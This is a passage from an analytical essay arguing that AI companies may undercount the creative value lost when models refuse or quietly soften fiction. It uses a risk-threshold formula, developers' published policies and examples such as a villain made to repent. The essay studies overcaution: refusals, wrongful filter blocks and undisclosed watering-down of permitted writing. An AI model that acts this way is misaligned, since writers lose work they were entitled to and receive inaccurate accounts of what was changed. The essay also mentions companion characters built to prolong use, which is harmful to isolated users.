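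The bias also appears in judgments of other wrongdoing. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* asked people about 12 offenses, each committed either by acting or by failing to act. People judged the omission less wrong for 11 of the 12. For euthanasia, they chose an average prison sentence of 15 months for acting and 10 for failing to act. For buying sex, the averages were 3.3 months and about 5 days.

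*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between responses to harmful actions and omissions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of those judging a harmful action would rate it worse than the average rating for the omission. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. There was some evidence of publication bias, which could have inflated the estimate. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, replicated the effect in judgments of morality and blame.

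Applying these results to fiction means extending them, because the experiments compare harmful actions with harmful omissions, whereas an unwritten chapter is usually a missed benefit. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* makes a similar extension to drugs that improve concentration, arguing that people may overlook the harm that more alert doctors could prevent. But a novel rarely prevents an injury, so the bias may work differently for fiction.

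It is also unclear whether a refusal is an omission. The company doesn't provide the chapter, but it did write the policy, train the model and install the filter. When the model makes the husband repent, it has clearly acted. And not everyone who judges actions more severely than omissions is making a mistake, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

### Harms that leave no record either

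Some harms of fiction and role-play are as hard to see as an unwritten story. A man who spends six hours a day with a role-play character may slowly lose touch with his friends. He may enjoy every conversation and never think of himself as harmed, or he may worry but be too embarrassed to tell anyone. Another user's attitude toward women may change a little over a year of violent stories, without any single conversation that anyone could identify as the cause.

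Bastiat warned about choices that bring a small benefit now and a great harm later, and pointed out that the reverse also happens. A pleasant role-play that gradually makes someone dependent would fit his warning, as would a refusal that avoids a complaint today but prevents a good novel from being written later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a role-play app has a million users and raises the share who become isolated from 2% to 2.5%. The app has isolated 5,000 people, but 20,000 others would have become isolated anyway, and nobody can tell which group a particular isolated user belongs to. The painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004, posed a similar problem. It raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, so doctors usually couldn't tell whether it had caused a particular patient's. Thalidomide's injuries were much easier to trace to the drug because they were distinctive.

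To detect the app's effect reliably, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use it or not, with nearly 14,000 in each group, and follow them for months. Measuring over-refusal is much easier, since a researcher can run a benchmark of 1,000 safe prompts in an afternoon, and the test doesn't depend on anyone becoming isolated or changing their attitudes.

How hard it is to prove cause depends on the kind of harm. In *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry*, Schauer observes that people seldom doubt whether offensive speech caused offense. They usually dispute whether the law may intervene. If a chatbot character insults someone and he gets upset, the cause is clear. But a gradual change in his attitudes could also have come from his friends, other media or his own unhappiness, which may be why he chose the stories.

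The incident databases don't fill this gap. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a study that finds higher rates of dependence without identifying specific events is classed as an "issue" rather than an incident, as is a study of biased filters. Even for known incidents, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* finds that some uncertainty is unavoidable and discusses how editors can handle doubts about the cause, extent and severity of harm. Editors record public allegations without deciding whether every claim is true, so the database's totals could miss private harms and include a few well-publicized ones that the chatbot didn't cause.

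### Comparing like with like

Both harms and creative losses are easiest to count when they happen at a particular time to someone who notices them and has a reason to report them. They are hardest to count when they are gradual, private or spread over many people. This divides each side roughly as follows:

| | Easier to count | Harder to count |
|---|---|---|
| Creative losses | Refusals in a test, wrongly suspended accounts, time spent rewording | Unnoticed softening, ideas that writers never tried, slightly less varied fiction |
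| Harms | Threats sent to a victim, injuries after a recorded conversation | Dependence, changed attitudes, harms that a refusal prevented |

Comparing recorded harms with recorded creative losses can mislead in either direction. If a company compares a lawsuit over a teenager's injury with a few refusal messages, the creative loss looks trivial because the novels that nobody wrote are missing. A critic can make the harm look trivial by comparing 10,000 wrongful refusals with a handful of confirmed cases of dependence, since most of the people who became dependent may never have told anyone.

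## Does undercounting make policies too cautious?

Undercounting creative losses makes a company too cautious only if those losses affect its decisions. A company that weighs lost stories against harms may refuse requests it should allow, because it has left out part of the loss. Better measurement would not change the decisions of a company that refuses whenever it sees a risk, because it doesn't consider the story's value.

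### The highest risk worth taking

Suppose a company is setting a policy for one kind of request, such as scenes in which a burglar gets into a locked house. A share p of the people who send it would use the reply to do harm, and each of them would cause harm H. Everyone else would get a story worth V. On average, complying does more good than harm when

(1 − p)V > pH

which is the same as

p < V / (V + H)

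The right-hand side is the threshold, which is the highest risk worth taking. If each misuse does 99 times as much harm as a story does good (V = 1 and H = 99), the threshold is 1%.

Now suppose the company notices only a tenth of each story's value, because most of the loss from refusing leaves no record. It puts 0.1 into the formula instead of 1, and its threshold falls to about 0.1%. It still makes the right decision about requests with a risk below 0.1% or above 1%, but it wrongly refuses everything in between. At a risk of 0.5%, 1,000 requests would produce 995 units of value and 495 of harm, so refusing them all loses 500 units of net value.

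If the company also notices only a tenth of the harm, the two errors cancel out:

| Share of story value counted | Share of harm counted | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1% | Correct |
| A tenth | All | 0.1% | Too cautious |
| A tenth | Half | 0.2% | Too cautious |
| A tenth | A tenth | 1% | Correct |
| All | A tenth | 9.2% | Too permissive |

Undercounting makes policies too cautious only if companies miss a larger share of creative losses than of harms. That is plausible for injuries that end in a lawsuit but doubtful for slow harms such as dependence on a role-play character.

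The damage also depends on how many requests fall between the two thresholds. The novelist's chapter about the abusive husband probably doesn't fall there. It contains no instructions, so the likeliest harm is that it distresses a reader. If that harm is as large as the chapter's value, the threshold is 50%, and counting only a tenth of the value lowers it to 9%. Far fewer than 9% of such requests seem likely to cause real distress, so if a company refuses the chapter, the cause is probably something else, such as a filter that misreads it or a fear of embarrassing headlines.

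### When softening looks free

The company can also soften the story. Suppose the softened version carries no risk and is worth S to the writer. Writing the story as requested is then better only when

p < (V − S) / (V − S + H)

This is the earlier threshold with V replaced by V − S, the value that softening removes. For a thriller without its bomb recipe, V − S might be only 0.02. If H is 99, the model should leave the recipe out whenever the risk is above about 0.02%. Making the husband repent takes much more away from his chapter. If it removes 0.6 of the chapter's value and H is 1, the model should write the chapter as requested at any risk up to 37.5%.

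But a company's records usually count a softened chapter as a successful answer. If the company trusts those records, it will think that V − S is zero, which makes the threshold zero too. It will then prefer the version with the remorseful husband however small the risk. Undercounting can therefore distort decisions about softening much more than decisions about refusing, where the company at least knows that the writer got nothing.

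### Rules that don't weigh

Under lexical priority, avoiding harm always comes first. Once the company recognizes a risk, it refuses no matter how good the story would be, so better estimates of expressive cost would not change its decisions.

The best argument for this rule is that the people who would be hurt never agreed to bear a risk so that strangers could have better fiction, and that many small pleasures shouldn't add up to a justification for killing someone. Under a purely weighted rule, they can. If a death counts as a million units of harm and an amusing limerick as one unit of good, 1,000,001 limericks outweigh the death. A strict rule is also harder to evade, since anyone who wants something dangerous can claim their novel is important.

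But almost any text carries some risk. A reader could copy a crime from a detective story or become distressed by a sad poem, so a company that applied the rule strictly would have to refuse nearly all fiction. In practice, it has to ignore risks below some level, such as one in a million. Choosing that level is a trade-off made in advance, because the company is deciding that some risks are worth taking for the sake of the stories.

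Supporters of weighing can point out that people already accept small risks of terrible harm for ordinary benefits. Some people die in traffic on the way to the theater, and few would close the theaters for that reason. Without weighing, the writer still loses something when a request is refused, but nobody asks whether the loss was worthwhile. But a weighted rule requires V, H and p, and nobody has reliable estimates of any of them.

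Mixed rules keep a few absolute limits and weigh everything else. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that firm rules make the most sense when mistakes would be severe, when case-by-case judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All of these conditions apply to instructions for making a nerve agent, but hardly any apply to a story with an unrepentant narrator. Under a mixed rule, undercounting can still affect both how the company weighs the remaining cases and which absolute limits it chooses.

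### What the companies' rules say

Under OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), users and developers can change most of the defaults but not the hard limits. The only content that OpenAI prohibits in every circumstance, including fiction, is sexual content involving minors. In one example, a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with his math teacher. The model must decline, but it can offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences.

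Dangerous instructions are also off limits, even for a good cause. But the rule covers only detailed, usable steps, so a model should still write a thriller's plot and leave out the recipe. The rule against erotica and extreme gore has an exception for art, and OpenAI set that rule at a level that lets the company itself vary it by product or by the user's age.

Users can't get an exception to the rule on erotica by arguing for one. In another example, a user asks why the model won't help him write erotica to read with his wife. OpenAI approves a reply that explains the policy and offers help with plot and character. It rejects, as a violation, a reply that accepts he has "made a really good case" and agrees to help. OpenAI may have weighed the value of erotica when it wrote the rule, but the value of this couple's story doesn't change what the model may write in the conversation.

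The documents differ on extremist writing. OpenAI bars content that praises violent extremism, with exceptions for contexts such as news, history and education. It doesn't mention fiction, so a model may refuse to write a convincing recruitment pamphlet for a novel. Askell and Carlsmith include fictional propaganda among the creative requests that a model should weigh, while recognizing that some people use creative work "as a shield".

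OpenAI acknowledges a cost of refusing, but mainly in public debate, where it writes that "refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda". When two of its highest-level rules conflict, though, the model "should default to inaction", which treats doing nothing as the safer mistake.

Anthropic's document is more explicit about the cost. Askell and Carlsmith write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and count creative value among the benefits that a model should weigh against harm. They list refusing to engage with fiction as overcautious, along with giving someone a watered-down version of what they asked for without saying why.

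Askell and Carlsmith also reject lexical priority for most decisions. They rank safety and ethics above helpfulness but call the ranking "holistic rather than strict", so helpfulness is more than a tie-breaker. Only seven hard constraints are absolute, covering mass-casualty weapons, child sexual abuse material and other extreme cases. Askell and Carlsmith accept that these constraints will occasionally lead to the wrong decision.

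For borderline requests, they suggest imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message. A model should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others, and do other tasks even if most senders mean harm. In the formula, the possible harm from one misuse of the first kind of task is about a million times the benefit to one honest user. For the second kind, the harm from each misuse is smaller than that benefit.

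However, their guidance is more detailed about harm than about benefit. They list eight considerations for judging how much weight a potential harm deserves, including its probability, its severity and whether the person consented. The same passage lists kinds of value a benefit can have but doesn't explain how to judge their size. A model that follows this guidance closely may estimate H carefully and guess at V.

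Google's rules for its generative AI products, as revised in December 2024, are also mixed. They ban content made for sexual gratification and content that incites violence, but allow exceptions on artistic grounds or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A private role-play would be hard to justify on grounds of public benefit, even if it mattered a great deal to the person playing.

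### Have the rules become stricter?

If policymakers undercount the stories that refusals prevent, we should expect their rules to be too strict, but not necessarily to keep getting stricter. The rules would tighten over time if policymakers added a restriction after every reported injury and never removed one because of the stories it prevented.

OpenAI's rules for adults don't fit that prediction. In February 2025, the company published a longer Model Spec that, according to The Decoder, moved away from extreme caution on sensitive topics and included plans for a "grown-up mode". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the spec's emphasis on user freedom was "pretty great". In tests, some newer models have also refused fewer harmless requests than older ones.

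OpenAI's plans for adult content have moved slowly. The company says many users and developers supported a grown-up mode after it released the first Model Spec in May 2024. In October 2025, it was still "exploring" how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. That month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said verified adults would be able to get erotica in December, but the change didn't happen that month. The company had heard the demand and publicly accepted it, so undercounting isn't an obvious explanation for the delay.

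Rules for minors have tightened. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose users role-play with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had talked with one of its characters for months. Other families also sued, and in November 2025 the company stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban presumably prevented dangerous conversations, but it also ended many harmless role-plays.

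In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18. One is to "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals", which comes close to giving safety absolute priority. Another is to avoid condescending to teenagers. The two could conflict when a 16-year-old wants help with a story about abuse, and the wording of the first suggests that caution would take precedence.

The rules loosened in some respects for adults and tightened for minors, which is evidence against a general drift toward caution. The changes for adults mostly concerned losses that people had noticed, such as refusals to discuss sensitive topics and the ban on erotica. OpenAI says that public feedback and problems seen during development are among the main reasons it updates the Model Spec. Softening that writers don't notice produces little feedback and few problems that developers would see, so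 we expect companies to correct it last, if at all.

### What the company gains and loses

A company could count every story correctly and still set the wrong threshold, because it doesn't receive the full value of a story or bear the full cost of a harm. Suppose it earns 1% of a story's value through subscriptions and bears half the cost of any harm through lawsuits and bad publicity. With V = 1 and H = 99, its most profitable threshold is about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the right one.

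The incentive reverses for harms that nobody traces to the company. If a lonely user's role-play keeps him subscribed and the company faces no consequences for his isolation, its most profitable policy is to continue the role-play however high the risk. The same company could therefore be too cautious about a violent short story and too permissive about a companion character that always tries to prolong the conversation. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimizing for users' benefit rather than for revenue or unhelpful time spent on its products, which suggests that the temptation exists.

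Competition generally pushes against strict rules. OpenAI lets developers add their own restrictions partly because it expects those who add too many to lose customers. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* notes that companies that introduce safety features early may carry an uneven burden. It also reports that OpenAI declared a "code red" over rival models, particularly Google's Gemini 3, and launched GPT-5.2 earlier than planned. But customers can leave only over restrictions they notice, so competition reduces refusals more than it reduces hidden softening.

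Lawsuits, regulators and most news coverage push toward caution, because a reporter can describe an injury more easily than an unwritten novel. Askell and Carlsmith propose a "dual newspaper test" that could partly correct for this. The model should consider whether a reporter covering harmful AI would object to its answer, and whether one covering preachy, paternalistic AI would. The second reporter would probably never hear about the husband's chapter, but the model would still consider her objection.

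### Good reasons for caution

Some caution is justified even when a company counts everything fairly, for example when its estimate of the risk is uncertain. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a kind of request leads to harm 0.1% of the time, and a 20% chance that the true figure is 10%. The most likely figure is far below the 1% threshold, but the average is about 2.1%, so the company should refuse until it knows more. By the same reasoning, a small chance that a story will be exceptionally good raises the average value of V.

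A novelist who is refused help can also write her chapter the next week, whereas a death caused by dangerous information can't be undone. Because millions of people use the same model, a bad policy makes it repeat the same mistake many times, whether the mistake is giving out dangerous information or refusing a harmless request. People sometimes use fiction as a pretext for requesting dangerous information, so presenting a request as a story doesn't make the information safe to provide.

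Young users are the hardest case because a company often doesn't know which users are young. An adult may find a manipulative character entertaining, while a lonely 13-year-old may treat him as a friend. A company that can't tell them apart has to choose one policy for both, and severe enough harm to a few children can outweigh a great deal of enjoyment by adults.

These reasons strongly support limiting instructions for making weapons and protecting children in long role-plays, but they give much less support for making the husband repent in a chapter for adult readers.

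### Bias, or a mechanism that could cause it?

Proving that companies undervalue fiction would require knowing the risk, harm and value of the requests they refuse. It is more practical to check whether they accept the same risk for other purposes. OpenAI lets its model list common shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper, even though a thief could pretend to own a shop. It reasons that withholding everything that could be misused would be impractical.

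Suppose a company accepts a 1% risk of misuse when answering the shopkeeper but refuses a heist scene that contains the same details and has a 0.2% risk. The possible harm is the same in both cases, so the company is treating answering the shopkeeper as at least five times as valuable as writing the scene. That may be reasonable, since shopkeepers lose money to thieves. But if the company showed the same preference across hundreds of varied pairs, it would have to explain why it values fiction so little. The refusal benchmarks described earlier don't make this comparison.

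The evidence shows how undercounting could make the written rules as a whole too cautious, but not that it has. OpenAI and Anthropic both discuss the downsides of refusing, and OpenAI has loosened some of its rules for adults. OpenAI's rule on extremism has no exception for fiction, which looks like the kind of oversight that undercounting would produce, but it is only one rule.

Wrongful blocks by filters are weak evidence of undercounting, because they usually break the company's own policy. A company that valued the lost stories more might spend more on fixing its filters, but the filters may also be hard to fix.

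Undercounting is most likely to matter for softening, which refusal rates and complaints both tend to miss. OLMo 3.1's villains became less faithful after preference training, but even there, nobody has shown that the developers softened them because they were weighing harm. More likely, they were training for pleasant answers and didn't check how this affected unpleasant characters.

### What would help?

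A company could publish a target for false refusals in fiction, such as refusing no more than 1% of the requests its policy permits. Measuring a rate that low to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 prompts. OpenAI has released tests for whether its models follow the Model Spec, but they use a small number of examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, so they can't provide a precise rate for fiction.

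A refusal target alone would also encourage softening, so the company would need a second target for how often stories keep the elements the writer specified. It would also need to measure how often the model answers requests it should refuse. None of these measures would show that the policy itself is too strict, because a refusal counts as false only if the policy allows the request.

Age checks could allow different thresholds for adults and minors. Suppose 100 people ask for a dark role-play, and 10 of them are minors. Each adult who gets the role-play gains 1 unit, and each minor who gets it suffers 20 units of harm. Without a check, allowing the role-play produces 90 units of good and 200 of harm. If a check classifies 95% of each group correctly, 85.5 adults and 0.5 minors get the role-play on average, which produces 85.5 units of good and 10 of harm.

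The age check makes the role-play worth allowing, although 4.5 adults lose access to it. But if the harm to each minor were 200 units, the few who slipped through would suffer 100 units in total, and the company should still refuse. Age checks therefore work best for material that is unsuitable for children but not extremely dangerous to them. They also don't help an adult who becomes dependent on a character. And a writer who has to show identification may stop asking for help with a story about her own abuse.

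An adult setting would help romance writers and others who want explicit scenes. It would do less for the novelist, whose chapter contains no explicit sex and little gore. To help her, the setting would have to cover tone and morality, with choices such as "don't redeem the villain" or "don't add a lesson". Developers would also have to train the model to respect those choices.

The easiest improvement may be to tell writers when a model has softened their work. OpenAI already requires a similar notice when local law forces its models to leave out material that its own rules would allow. The notice must state what kind of information is missing and why. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want a model to disclose any part of a task it isn't doing. A short note such as "I've left out the explicit details" would let the writer object or go elsewhere, and would let the company count these cases.

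Such notes would cover only deliberate omissions. If the husband repents because training made remorse the usual ending, the model may not identify his remorse as a change, and so would not note it.
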